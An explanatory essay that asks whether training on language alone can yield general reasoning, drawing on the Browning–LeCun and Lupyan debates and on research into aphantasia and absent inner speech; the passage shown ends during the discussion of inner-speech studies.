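# What human variation in inner experience implies about whether language alone suffices for intelligence

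## What does it mean to say that language alone is enough for intelligence?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text to produce text. Such programs now pass professional examinations and prove theorems, but researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a system that has only processed words could learn to reason in general, including about where things are and what causes what. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) traces one side of this dispute to Aristotle and Hume, who tied thought to images and sense impressions, and the other to Plato and Descartes, who believed that the intellect could work without the senses. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes unprecedented investment in the bet that superhuman AI could emerge from learning patterns in language at sufficient scale.

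Some people form no mental images, some report no inner voice, some have never seen, and some have lost language through brain damage. These differences seem to bear on whether language alone is enough for intelligence, but two inferences people might draw from them have gaps. The first is that if a person born blind can learn about colour from conversation, perhaps a machine can learn about it from text. The second is that reasoning may depend on something a machine trained on words never acquires, if a person without language can still plan a route.

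In *AI and the limits of language*, a 2022 essay in Noema magazine, Browning and LeCun argued that a system trained on words alone "will never approximate human intelligence", because most human knowledge is not linguistic. Browning is a philosopher, and LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that language is a compressed model of the world from which a strong enough learner can recover many of the concepts and causal relations that support human thought.

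### How a model learns from text

Both camps start from the same training procedure. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Over a large body of text, training moves the model toward whatever internal arrangement lowers the average penalty, and nobody specifies that arrangement in advance.

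The model is then trained further. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes the main methods: experts write good answers for the model to learn from, people rate its outputs, and a computer can run or check outputs that are programs or proofs.

A text-trained model is a language model trained on text, including code, but not on images, sound or video. A multimodal model is also trained on images or other media. It remains multimodal even when it answers a written question about the layout of a room, so its success tells us little about what a model can learn from words alone. Many well-known systems are poor test cases because they are multimodal. Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that LeCun now describes large language models as good at capturing knowledge from text, images and video, but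 still faults them for an unreliable grasp of physical cause and effect, so his criticism now extends beyond models trained only on text.

### The argument that sentences leave too much out

Browning and LeCun begin with an old view of knowledge, that knowing something means grasping the right sentence and how it connects to other true sentences. On this view, someone who read everything would know everything. Early AI researchers followed a similar approach when they entered facts and logical rules by hand, and Browning and LeCun see the same assumption behind the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation.

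They object that every way of representing things compresses them, and each leaves out something different. Language is good for describing discrete objects, their properties and their relations, but bad for describing an irregular shape, the workings of a complicated mechanism or the movements that keep a surfer upright. Images and recordings capture some of this easily, though they have gaps too, since no picture can show "either Picasso or Twombly". Skills capture more of it, in a form that the people who have them often cannot put into words.

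The next step in the argument is that a sentence conveys little by itself. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" could mean a writing pen or a playpen, and a listener works out which from knowing about boxes and pens. People can speak this briefly because they share an understanding of the world that they did not get from words. A model trained on text therefore receives what people wrote without the understanding they assumed their readers had. Browning and LeCun compare such a model to a student who has picked up the jargon of a subject without knowing what the subject is about.

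The essay grants that a model that must predict the right answer to a puzzle has to acquire some real skill at puzzles, because the right answers are few and the wrong ones endless, and that this brings "some genuine understanding". It also grants that models recover context from the surrounding sentences. These concessions expose a weakness in the argument, because the fact that a single sentence carries little information does not show that a very large number of them together carry little. One sentence about a pen reveals almost nothing about the size of pens, but thousands of sentences about what people keep in pens, lose in their pockets and build for small children narrow it down considerably. Whether language carries enough information about shapes and mechanisms needs to be tested, and some of the essay's observations, such as a memory of roughly one paragraph, described the models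 of 2022 and no longer hold.

### The argument that language is a model of the world

Lupyan and colleagues also think of language as compression, but they emphasize that earlier generations did the compressing. A vocabulary holds thousands of abstractions that those generations found useful and passed on. Very few people could invent number words, yet children learn them as they learn to speak. Anyone who learns a language therefore receives the results of a great deal of thinking that no individual could repeat.

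To learn that "morning" often follows "Good", a model only needs to track which words follow which. Predicting the next word across recipes, quarrels and scientific papers takes more, because what people write depends on how things behave and on what the writers want. So, the argument goes, a large enough model under enough pressure to predict will come to represent the structure that produced the text. Lupyan and colleagues call that structure the human *umwelt*, a term for the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it. They include relations between perceptual qualities, as well as causal links that theorists had thought no one could learn from passive observation, let alone of language.

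Proponents of the view that language alone is enough for intelligence find support in the order in which abilities appear. Theorists had treated certain capacities as prerequisites for learning a language, including pragmatic inference (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) and systematicity (being able to understand "John loves Mary" if one understands "Mary loves John"). Language models begin training with neither and acquire both from text.

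The claim covers "many" conceptual and causal structures and applies to a "sufficiently powerful" learner, so a defender can always explain a failure by saying that the model was too small. A test therefore has to fix the size of the model and the amount of text beforehand. No model, however powerful, can recover from text a regularity that makes no difference to what anyone writes. The disagreement with Browning and LeCun is over how much of shape, movement and mechanism affects what people write.

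### Sufficiency and necessity

The two positions, as stated, could both be true, because a model might recover many conceptual structures from text and still not understand everything a human does. A more definite proposition, the *sufficiency claim*, is that training on language alone can produce general reasoning, including reasoning about space and causes. The *necessity claim* is that a mind cannot reason, or cannot learn to reason, without language.

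People often use evidence about whether language is necessary for intelligence to argue about whether it is sufficient, and vice versa. Browning and LeCun point out that crows, octopuses and primates are intelligent without language. This counts against the claim that language is necessary, but it doesn't show that a system can't become intelligent by learning from text alone. Lupyan and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her co-authors Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson regard language as a tool for communication, and thought as independent of language. Even if they are right, a text-trained model might still learn to reason.

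Lupyan and colleagues reject that view of human thought and lean towards a restricted form of the necessity claim. They expect AI systems trained only on nonlinguistic data to achieve the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but to struggle with analogy and with a sophisticated understanding of other minds. They say the direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained with and without language.

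The sufficiency claim is also limited to reasoning and does not cover bodily skill. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) warns that knowledge from text may not be enough for a robot asked to pass a fragile cup, which could be true even if language is enough for reasoning. Language could also be enough eventually even if text is an inefficient way to learn. LeCun has argued that a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from all online text, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, call next-word prediction an inefficient way to match a vision model's representations.

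Ma and Narayanan (2026) take an intermediate position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. Grounding connects words to perception or action, rather than only to other words. Embodiment, as they define it, is spatial presence in the physical world. They accept that a system can predict text without grounding, but argue that to understand causes it must act and receive feedback on what its actions changed. A digital environment, they argue, can supply that feedback as well as a physical one. If they are right, predicting text would not be enough for intelligence, but a body would not be necessary. Their argument also makes it slightly less clear what counts as "language alone". A model that writes programs during training and learns from whether they run still counts as text-trained, because it has seen no images and heard no sound, but it has learned from something besides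 what people wrote.

### Training, format and experience

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. The training question is what a system learned from. The format question is whether it reasons in sentences, in something like pictures or maps, or in some other code. The experience question is what, if anything, the system is conscious of while it reasons.

Chalmers similarly distinguishes input, experience and picture-like representation within the idea of sensing. Ordinary seeing involves all three, but each can be absent in other cases. Mental imagery needs no outside input at the time, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor need not represent anything in a picture-like way.

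Browning and LeCun don't keep the questions separate. Their central claim is about training, but their contrast between sentences and maps is about format. Near the end, they add a claim about experience, that linguistic knowledge is the wrong kind for "developing awareness or being a person", which their earlier steps do not establish. Yet their own scheme separates training from format. They class the knowledge in a trained neural network with muscle memory, as nonlinguistic. A language model is a trained neural network, so by their classification it can learn from sentences without storing what it learned as sentences. Lupyan and colleagues make a compatible point about people: language can shape thinking and perceiving without being the medium of either.

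Words re-enter the process when a model writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer. Lupyan and colleagues compare this to inner speech and note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all. LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, objects to using language for this reasoning. He wants systems to search for solutions in an abstract, continuous representation, as he believes humans do. Someone could agree with him on this point and still think that text contains enough to learn from.

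### Four groups of people

The human cases divide along the same lines. Aphantasia is the reported absence of voluntary mental images. Psychologists distinguish object imagery, which is imagining how things look, from spatial imagery, which is imagining where things are and how they move. Anendophasia is the reported absence of inner speech. Aphantasia and anendophasia are both defined by what people say about their own minds, so they are mainly evidence about experience. They are evidence about format only to the extent that a missing experience reflects a missing process, and a process may well run without the person noticing it.

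Congenital blindness is blindness from birth, so nothing the person knows comes from their own sight. Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage. In severe cases, people lose grammar in both speech and comprehension.

| Group | What is missing | What remains | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with aphantasia | Voluntary mental images, by their own report | Sight and the other senses, movement, language | Experience; format, if the report reflects the underlying process |
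| People with anendophasia | Inner speech, by their own report | Spoken and written language, all the senses | Experience; format, with the same proviso |
| People blind from birth | All visual input | Touch, hearing, movement, language | Training |
| People with severe aphasia | Grammar, in speaking and in understanding | The senses, movement, and whatever they learned while they had language | Format; a test of the necessity claim |

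Aphasia in adults is evidence about whether a person can reason without language now. It is much weaker evidence about whether that person could have learned to reason without it, because the damage usually comes after decades of talking and reading. Deaf children who grow up without access to a sign language are better evidence about learning, because they also missed those years of language.

None of these groups is a human equivalent of a text-trained model, which would be a person who had taken in a library without ever seeing, hearing, touching or moving anything. People with aphantasia have spent their lives looking at things, and people blind from birth have spent theirs handling objects and finding their way between them. Chalmers points out that Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned as an example, had touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses, and was not born deaf or blind. He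 knows of no human being who has lacked every working sense from birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Language models also differ from people in taking in orders of magnitude more language than any person does.

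## Can people who form no mental images reason about space?

In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton reported on a questionnaire that asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe the image. To his astonishment, most of the scientists who replied said they saw no image, yet people like them could describe what they had seen in lifelike detail. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this lack of mental images aphantasia in 2015. If people with aphantasia can still work out how an object would look from behind, then spatial reasoning does not require conscious images. They must be using something else, possibly words.

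### How researchers identify aphantasia

Most studies use the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Respondents try to picture four scenes, including a rising sun and the front of a shop, and rate four details of each from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). The sixteen ratings add up to a score between 16 and 80.

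Researchers disagree about where aphantasia begins. A score of 16 on the questionnaire means no image on any item, but studies have set the upper limit for aphantasia at 23, 25, 30 or 32. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) points out that someone could score 32 by reporting moderately clear images on some items and none on others. Most volunteers with aphantasia score near the bottom, though. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020), the aphantasia group averaged about 18, with 70% scoring exactly 16, while a comparison group averaged 58. Estimates of aphantasia's prevalence range from 1% to 4%, depending on the criterion. The questionnaire covers only vision. In one large survey that Phillips cites, about 30% of people with aphantasia lacked only visual imagery, while about 24% reported no imagery in any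 sense.

Nobody can check whether one person's "vague and dim" matches another's, so researchers have looked for signs of imagery that don't depend on self-ratings. One method uses binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different pattern, such as red stripes and green stripes, and people see the patterns alternate instead of blend. When Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson told participants which pattern to imagine beforehand, those with typical imagery tended to see that pattern first, but those with aphantasia did not. Other researchers measured bodily responses. Most people's pupils respond to an imagined bright shape as they would to a real one, but the pupils of people with aphantasia do not. Frightening stories made control participants sweat but had almost no effect on people with aphantasia, although frightening pictures affected both groups.

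In the rivalry and pupil experiments, researchers asked people to form images, but someone who believes they cannot do this may not try. Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, therefore designed a task that did not mention imagery. Participants first saw a red patch with horizontal lines and a blue patch with vertical lines, fifty times each. In the test, a plain red or blue circle flashed for 150 milliseconds, then a striped patch appeared in colour or in black, and participants reported the direction of its lines. If a red circle automatically revives an image of the red patch, people should be quicker to answer "horizontal" after seeing it.

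Purkart and colleagues in Lyon tested 151 people online, 89 of them with aphantasia. Control participants answered about 30 milliseconds faster when the circle matched the patch. People with aphantasia were about 2 milliseconds faster, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The group concludes that people with aphantasia fail to generate images, rather than generating them without noticing.

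The explanation is less clear than the result. The researchers argue that a verbal rule such as "blue patches have vertical lines" would not have helped with black patches, where the effect also appeared. But participants were reporting line direction, so a remembered link between blue and vertical could have sped up the answer whatever colour the patch was, and the controls' advantage may not come from images. *Neurodiversity in mental simulation* (Welker, Pető-Plaszkó and colleagues, 2025) found that priming with concepts changed perception across the range of imagery vividness, while priming with visual imagery did not. In an experiment described by the Aphantasia Network, a website about the condition, people with and without aphantasia were both quicker to recognise a brown dog than a white one after reading about a dog in mud. Information about colour can evidently become active in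 people who report no coloured image.

### Why rotation times looked like evidence for pictures

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional block figures and asked whether the two figures were the same shape. Response time rose in a straight line with the angle between them:

response time = a + b × angle

Here *a* is the time needed to look, decide and press a button, and *b* is the extra time for each degree of rotation. We would expect *b* to be constant if people turned a figure in their minds at a steady speed, through all the positions in between. Participants said they were doing this. If they were instead consulting a list of facts about each figure, there is no obvious reason why a difference of 120 degrees should take longer than one of 60.

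The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn took results of this kind as evidence that mental images have a pictorial format, in which each part of the image stands for a part of the object and distances within the image correspond to distances in the world. In one of his own experiments, people memorised a map of an island and then shifted their attention from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer this took.

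Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, argued that the underlying format was descriptive, meaning that it states relations, such as "the hut is north of the well", in symbols that need not resemble what they stand for. To explain the timing, he argued that people know real objects pass through intermediate positions and longer journeys take longer, so they reproduce the timing of the real event when asked to imagine turning or scanning. He also argued that people could solve many of Kosslyn's tasks without images.

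Response times alone cannot settle whether people rotate a mental picture. A program that stores an object's orientation as a number, and changes that number a few degrees at a time, would also take longer over larger angles. People turn a figure in depth as easily as they turn it flat on the page. This counts against the idea that they rotate a flat picture, because they would have to redraw it as hidden surfaces came into view. Phillips concludes, as earlier researchers did, that people rotate a three-dimensional layout of parts without much visual detail.

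The dispute was about the format of mental representations, whereas people with aphantasia report on their experience. A defender of Kosslyn can say that these people have pictorial representations but are not conscious of them. Their performance on mental rotation tasks can still show whether the experience of seeing a shape turn in the mind contributes to the answer.

### Rotating shapes without seeing them turn

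The first detailed case was a man known as MX, who suddenly lost the ability to visualise. On a standard rotation task he was as accurate as the comparison group but, according to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, almost 40% slower. His times also followed a different pattern, which *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes as essentially flat between 40 and 160 degrees. MX said he compared the angles in the two drawings by eye. He seems to have done the task without mental rotation.

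People with lifelong aphantasia do not generally show this flat pattern. Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*, compared twenty people who scored 25 or below on the VVIQ with twenty typical imagers of similar age and estimated IQ. Each person judged 96 pairs of block figures that differed by 40, 85 or 220 degrees, and the researchers told them not to use their hands or heads to help. The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, and both took longer at larger angles. The seventeen people who scored 16 were slower than the controls when analysed separately, but the researchers advise caution about this result because they ran many additional tests on that subgroup.

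The same participants also did two tasks that require holding a layout in memory. In one, boxes changed colour in sequence and people tapped them in the same order. Both groups typically managed sequences of seven. In the other, people worked out in their heads the fewest moves needed to rearrange three coloured balls. Accuracy was again similar, though people with aphantasia tended to be slower on the hardest problems. With twenty people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the results rule out anything close to an inability to do these tasks.

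Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, tested a larger group on block figures and on a drawing of a human figure. People with aphantasia were slower and more accurate than controls on both tasks. Controls who answered faster on the block figures made more mistakes, which is the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy. Among people with aphantasia, those who answered faster were also more accurate. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* found the same general pattern across the literature, with equal or higher accuracy and often longer response times.

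In this experiment, controls mostly said they turned the whole object, while people with aphantasia favoured analytic strategies, which work through features of the figure. Yet response times rose linearly with angle in both groups. One possibility is that analytic comparison also takes longer at larger angles, in which case the linear rise was never good evidence for a rotating picture. The other is that people with aphantasia were rotating something and described it badly. Either possibility weakens the original inference from response times that people consciously see an image turn.

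### Drawing and reasoning

Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked people to study photographs of scenes and then draw them from memory. As Phillips reports the results, people with aphantasia drew fewer objects and less detail than controls, although they did as well when copying a photograph in front of them. They placed and sized the objects they drew from memory as accurately as controls did.

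Phillips warns that people with aphantasia may not have forgotten all the objects missing from their drawings. They also drew fewer objects that had never been in the photograph, which suggests that they left out anything they were unsure of. This caution does not explain how accurately they placed the objects they did draw.

People with and without aphantasia perform similarly on tests of general reasoning. *Unsupervised clustering reveals spatial and verbal cognitive profiles in aphantasia and typical imagery* compared 45 people with aphantasia and 51 controls online. Participants completed short versions of Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the rule behind a grid of figures, and a thirty-item test of rotation, orientation and spatial visualisation. They also completed tests of verbal reasoning, reading comprehension and memory span. On every test, the statistical evidence favoured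 no difference between the groups, though people with aphantasia reported relying more on verbal strategies.

An analysis that ignored the labels "aphantasia" and "control" then sorted the same people into three clusters. One contained 32 people, all with aphantasia, who favoured verbal strategies. Another contained 34 controls with strong visual imagery. The third contained 13 people with aphantasia and 17 controls, and stood out for spatial imagery. It also did better than the cluster of visualisers on verbal reasoning and spatial memory, but some difference was expected because the researchers had used those scores to form the clusters. The clusters did not differ on two tests that weren't used to form them. Only 96 of the 1,200 people who opened the study finished it, which limits how far the proportions generalise. Still, people who lack visual imagery may rely on quite different resources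 from one another.

*Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia* (Suggate, Milton and Tree, 2026) suggests that visual images can sometimes hinder mental comparisons. The study tested 48 people with aphantasia and 95 people without it on questions such as whether a lemon or an avocado is rounder. The aphantasia group averaged 96% correct and the other group 93%, with no reliable difference in speed. When describing how they had answered, 49% of people with aphantasia mentioned reasoning from facts about the objects, compared with 8% of the others, 71% of whom described using imagery. The aphantasia group was better educated, although education did not predict performance in the researchers' models. Most of the questions concerned colour, sound and texture, so the results are stronger evidence about knowledge of objects than about spatial reasoning.

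Le Clézio, Delem and colleagues (2026) studied abstract reasoning more directly in *Is Aphantasia Characterized By a Different Cognitive Style That Shapes Reasoning?* Typical imagers solve problems more slowly when the content is easy to picture but the picture is irrelevant to the answer, such as working out which of three dogs is dirtiest. The slowdown was smaller in people with aphantasia, especially in those who reported no imagery at all. Aphantasia Network's *When Mental Images Get in the Way* explains the theory behind this work, which is that people reason with mental models of how things are related, and that picturing the things themselves in detail is an unnecessary extra step.

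### Hidden images or other strategies?

Phillips reviews four explanations of why people who report no images do so well. The simplest is that they have images like everyone else's but describe them differently. People could easily give similar images different vividness ratings. But many people with aphantasia report clear imagery in other senses. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, imagines sounds well and notices nothing comparable visually. It would be odd if such people used the rating scale normally for sounds but not for sights. His argument is weaker for the quarter or so of people with aphantasia who report no imagery in any sense, since they have nothing to compare with.

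People with aphantasia may instead have conscious images and fail to notice them. This account would also have to explain why their introspection fails for voluntary visual images but works well for sounds, emotions and ordinary seeing. Neither bad description nor bad introspection explains why their pupils don't respond to imagined light.

The philosopher Bence Nanay has proposed instead that the images are present but unconscious. Brain imaging offers some support. In one experiment, researchers could tell from activity in early visual areas which line direction a person was remembering, equally well in people with aphantasia and controls. The clearer this signal was, the better the person did. Another team could also work out what people with aphantasia had been told to imagine, but the activity was spread across both hemispheres and, unlike in controls, did not match the activity produced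 by seeing the same thing. Visual areas therefore represent something about the stimulus, possibly in another format.

Unconscious images should still affect rivalry, pupils and sweating, unless consciousness produces those effects. Nanay replies that voluntary images in aphantasia do not have the usual priming effect, but Phillips sees no independent reason to believe this. Matthias Michel and colleagues suggest that participants did not bother to form images when the task did not require it. But in the pupil experiment, people with aphantasia showed the normal increase in pupil size when they had more items to imagine, a sign that they were trying. In the story experiment, the researchers checked that people had understood what they read. The Lyon result also counts against Nanay's view, though there is doubt about what the task measures.

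The remaining explanation on Phillips's list is that people with aphantasia have no imagery and use other methods, such as putting things into words. Scholz (2024), in *The Visualizer's Fallacy*, warns that success on an "imagery task" doesn't prove that the person used imagery. Some experiments provide direct evidence of verbal strategies. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, but in one memory experiment people with aphantasia did not, as if they had stored a label such as "two o'clock". MX did worse on a task about positions in a grid when he had to keep repeating the word "the", which interferes with verbal rehearsal. Tapping a pattern, which interferes with spatial memory, did not affect his performance, whereas most people are affected by the tapping and not by the repetition.

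Knight and colleagues (2022) tried to block verbal strategies. They showed participants a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern and asked for the direction of the stripes nine seconds later. On half the trials, participants also had to remember a sequence of dots in the meantime. Those with the minimum VVIQ score did as well as controls. They seem unlikely to have named an arbitrary angle precisely in so little time, although the experiment does not rule this out.

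### Spatial imagery as the missing piece

Phillips argues that all four explanations treat imagery as a single ability that a person has more or less of. He separates object imagery, which includes colour and brightness, from spatial imagery, which can be so abstract that it belongs to no particular sense. Building on a 2019 proposal by Olesya Blazhenkova and Ekaterina Pechenkova, he argues that most people diagnosed with aphantasia lack object imagery but have spatial imagery.

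The distinction between object and spatial imagery explains results that otherwise seem to conflict. The pupil, rivalry and sweating tests depend on object imagery, because pupils respond to imagined brightness, the rivalry task used coloured patterns, and imagining only where things are is unlikely to make anyone sweat. Rotating blocks, rearranging balls and remembering a line's direction need only spatial imagery. The VVIQ's questions are about sunrises and shopfronts, so a person who imagines only a layout would naturally answer "no image at all".

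Brain damage can impair object imagery while sparing spatial imagery, or the reverse. Neurologists have described patients who could no longer imagine colours, faces or animals but did well on rotation and map tasks, and others with the opposite problem. In a survey of 434 people, 3.1% reported lacking object imagery, 3.5% reported lacking spatial imagery and one person reported lacking both. When MX later did a rotation task with letters, his response times rose with the angle and his brain activity included an electrical signal typical of mental rotation, though not when the letters were mirror-reversed. He may have rotated some stimuli and used another method for others.

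Phillips also believes that spatial imagery in aphantasia is usually conscious, because people report it when asked. Several studies found that people with aphantasia rate their spatial imagery as highly as controls do. In Purkart and colleagues' study, however, the aphantasia group averaged 41 on a spatial scale that runs from 15 to 75, while controls averaged nearly 46. The gap in object imagery was much larger (24 against 46). These ratings are weak evidence about consciousness. One item is a statement about being able to easily imagine and rotate three-dimensional figures, and a person might agree with it because they are good at rotation puzzles.

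His account has two further problems. First, he counts abstract layouts, imagined touch, imagined movement and schematic visual images all as spatial imagery, a category so broad that almost any success that does not involve words fits it. Second, the Lyon experiment seems to conflict with his explanation of Knight's memory task. He says people with aphantasia succeed at that task because they can represent line direction, a spatial property, without a picture. In Lyon, however, the coloured circle did not bring the matching direction to mind, even when the patch was black and only direction mattered. He could reply that the circle was linked to the patch's appearance and never directly to its direction, but this would need testing.

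### Physics without graphics

Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, draw a similar division from video game engineering. In a typical game, one piece of software tracks where objects are and how they move and collide, and another computes the colours, textures and lighting that appear on the screen. The first can run even when nothing is displayed. Balaban and Ullman propose that people's mental simulations have the same two parts, physical simulation and graphical rendering, and use this division to explain findings about object tracking, the brain's visual pathways and aphantasia. On this view, people with aphantasia have intact physical simulation but impaired graphical rendering.

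This claim is about processes, so it does not require the simulation to be conscious, whereas Phillips thinks spatial imagery is conscious. It is also more specific about the mechanism. To judge whether two block figures match, the mind would update a coarse model of one until it lined up with the other, without using their colours or shading.

If simulation can do so much without rendering, what is rendering for? Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, suggest that its main use is social, because it helps people revisit and share experience. People with aphantasia tend to remember their own past as facts and report little sense of reliving it. They also tend to be less absorbed by fiction, to feel less empathy when someone describes a misfortune in words, and to be slower to recognise emotions. These findings are correlations, several of them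 from questionnaires, and Zeman and colleagues acknowledge many exceptions, including successful artists with aphantasia. *Emotion may indirectly link rendering and social reasoning* (2026), the next article in the same issue, raises the possibility that the connection runs through emotion.

Zeman and colleagues also note that engineers designed game engines while brains evolved, so brains may not separate simulation from rendering as cleanly as game engines do. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) points out that nobody can directly observe the mechanism of mental rotation, and that conscious visual experience accompanies rotation in most people, so it is unclear whether the experience helps them perform it.

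Shape is a problem for any two-part scheme because a simulation must include an object's shape to predict what it will bump into, but the exact outline of a face or an animal is also part of how it looks. Brain damage can separately impair imagery for faces, letters, colours and the shapes of objects, which suggests more than two components. Rendering may also help with some practical spatial tasks. People with aphantasia were slower to find hidden objects in crowded scenes, perhaps because they could not hold the target's appearance in mind while they searched.

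### Words or layouts?

These objections do not overturn the main conclusion that much spatial reasoning does not require conscious mental images. People who report no visual images, and whose pupil responses show no sign of them, rotate shapes and solve spatial puzzles about as accurately as everyone else.

People who form no mental images do not necessarily use words instead. Verbal and analytic methods clearly help some people with some tasks, and the cluster of people with aphantasia who favour verbal strategies may use them often. But putting every object in a drawing in the right place at the right size would take a long description, and Knight's participants had little time to describe anything. A nonverbal representation of layout is a more plausible explanation than words for tasks like these. It need not be visual, since people blind from birth can mentally rotate shapes they have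 felt.

People with aphantasia can reason about space, so a text-trained model would not be incapable of it merely because it had no mental images. A harder objection to the claim that language suffices is that any sense of layout these people use could have come from a lifetime of seeing and handling things. Their success does not show that a learner could acquire the same sense from text. Finding that out requires testing the models themselves.

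## Can people think without an inner voice?

Many people with aphantasia say they work problems out in words, which raises the question of how much the words contribute. Psychologists call silently talking to oneself inner speech. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought it grew out of conversation. *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) summarises his account, in which children first solve problems by talking with adults, then talk themselves through problems aloud, most of all in the preschool years, and eventually do so silently. Some philosophers hold that at least some kinds of thought consist of natural language.

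If thinking depended on silent words, people without them should find it hard to think. In BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, Jesse Koski says he has never had any speech or words in his mind. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) proposes the name anendophasia for this absence and tests whether it affects what people can do.

### What people with little inner speech find harder

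Nedergaard and Lupyan started with 1,037 students and online workers who had already answered a questionnaire about their inner experience, including an item about thinking problems through as a conversation with oneself. They invited people who scored low or high on inner speech. The 46 low scorers who took part came from the bottom 20% of the pool, and the 47 high scorers from roughly the top 30%. The groups were similar in age, gender and education.

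In a memory task, participants saw five written words one at a time and typed them back in order. With unrelated words, high scorers put an average of 4.2 in the right position and low scorers 3.7. Low scorers also did worse than high scorers with words that sound alike, such as "bought" and "caught", and with words that only look alike, such as "rough" and "dough".

In a second task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether the names of the objects rhymed. When rhyming names had similar spellings, as "sock" and "clock" do, high scorers were right 92% of the time and low scorers 84%. When the spellings were less alike, as with "drawer" and "door", the figures were 84% and 78%. Low scorers also took about a tenth of a second longer to answer, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Some later papers, including *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026),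 nevertheless describe them as slower.

The other two tasks showed no link with inner speech. In one, people alternately added 3 to a number and subtracted 3 from the next, sometimes with a colour or sign to show which to do and sometimes from memory. Repeating a word aloud makes this kind of switching harder, so the researchers thought people with little inner speech might lose track without a cue. Without one, low scorers got 93% right and high scorers 95%, which was not a reliable difference. In the last task, people judged whether two silhouettes were identical. They took about 80 milliseconds longer to tell apart two different cats, or two different dogs, than a cat and a dog. Some researchers attribute such delays to the word the two animals share, but the delay was similar in both groups.

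Low scorers who said they had talked aloud during the tasks performed about as well as high scorers on memory and rhyming, which suggests that speech helped whether it was silent or aloud. But participants chose whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution because the study had little statistical power to detect such interactions.

Even for simple differences between the groups, the study could reliably detect only those of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects on switching or perception. The researchers also did not preregister the study by publicly committing to their analyses beforehand. Many low scorers reported some inner speech, so the study compared people with less and more of it rather than isolating those with none. None of the tasks tested general reasoning. Adding and subtracting 3 came closest, but it mostly tested whether people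 could keep track of what to do next. The results suggest that inner speech helps people remember words and compare their sounds, but do not show whether it helps them draw conclusions.

The memory results also hint that low scorers process the sounds of words without hearing an inner voice. People confuse similar-sounding words in memory, and the usual explanation is that they store words partly by sound. Low scorers recalled about 0.7 fewer words per list when the words sounded similar than when they were unrelated, and high scorers recalled about 0.8 fewer. There was no reliable difference between the groups, although Nedergaard and Lupyan had thought the effect might be weaker in low scorers.

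### Do some people really have no inner speech?

Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that Nedergaard and Lupyan's groups performed differently but argues that their study offers no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech. Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* suggests that people who report no inner voice may have one without noticing it, or may mistake it for something else. The article argues that a real absence should cause serious problems with planning, memory and self-control, because stroke patients who lose their inner voice report them. But a stroke can also damage other abilities, and, as the article itself suggests, someone who has never had an inner voice may have learned other ways to do these things.

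The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method called descriptive experience sampling to find out what people experience from moment to moment. Participants carry a beeper through an ordinary day. When it sounds at random, they note what they were experiencing just then, and an interviewer questions them about it in detail, generally the next day. Over several interviews, they get better at describing what they experienced instead of what they assume thinking is like.

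According to the Mount Royal University article, inner speech is typically present at about a quarter of the beeps. Hurlburt and his collaborators say that many participants overreport it in their first samples. In *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought*, Krempel (2023) suggests that people might overestimate inner speech because many assume that thinking happens in words. They also have to use words to report a thought, and may conclude that the thought itself was verbal.

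Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, agrees with Nedergaard and Lupyan, against Lind, that many people almost never speak inwardly, but he says that a questionnaire cannot establish this. Psychologists often validate a questionnaire by showing that its scores predict behaviour. For example, low scores for inner speech predicted more mistakes with rhymes. That method makes sense for something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, but Hurlburt argues that anendophasia is an experience, so researchers need faithful descriptions of what people experienced.

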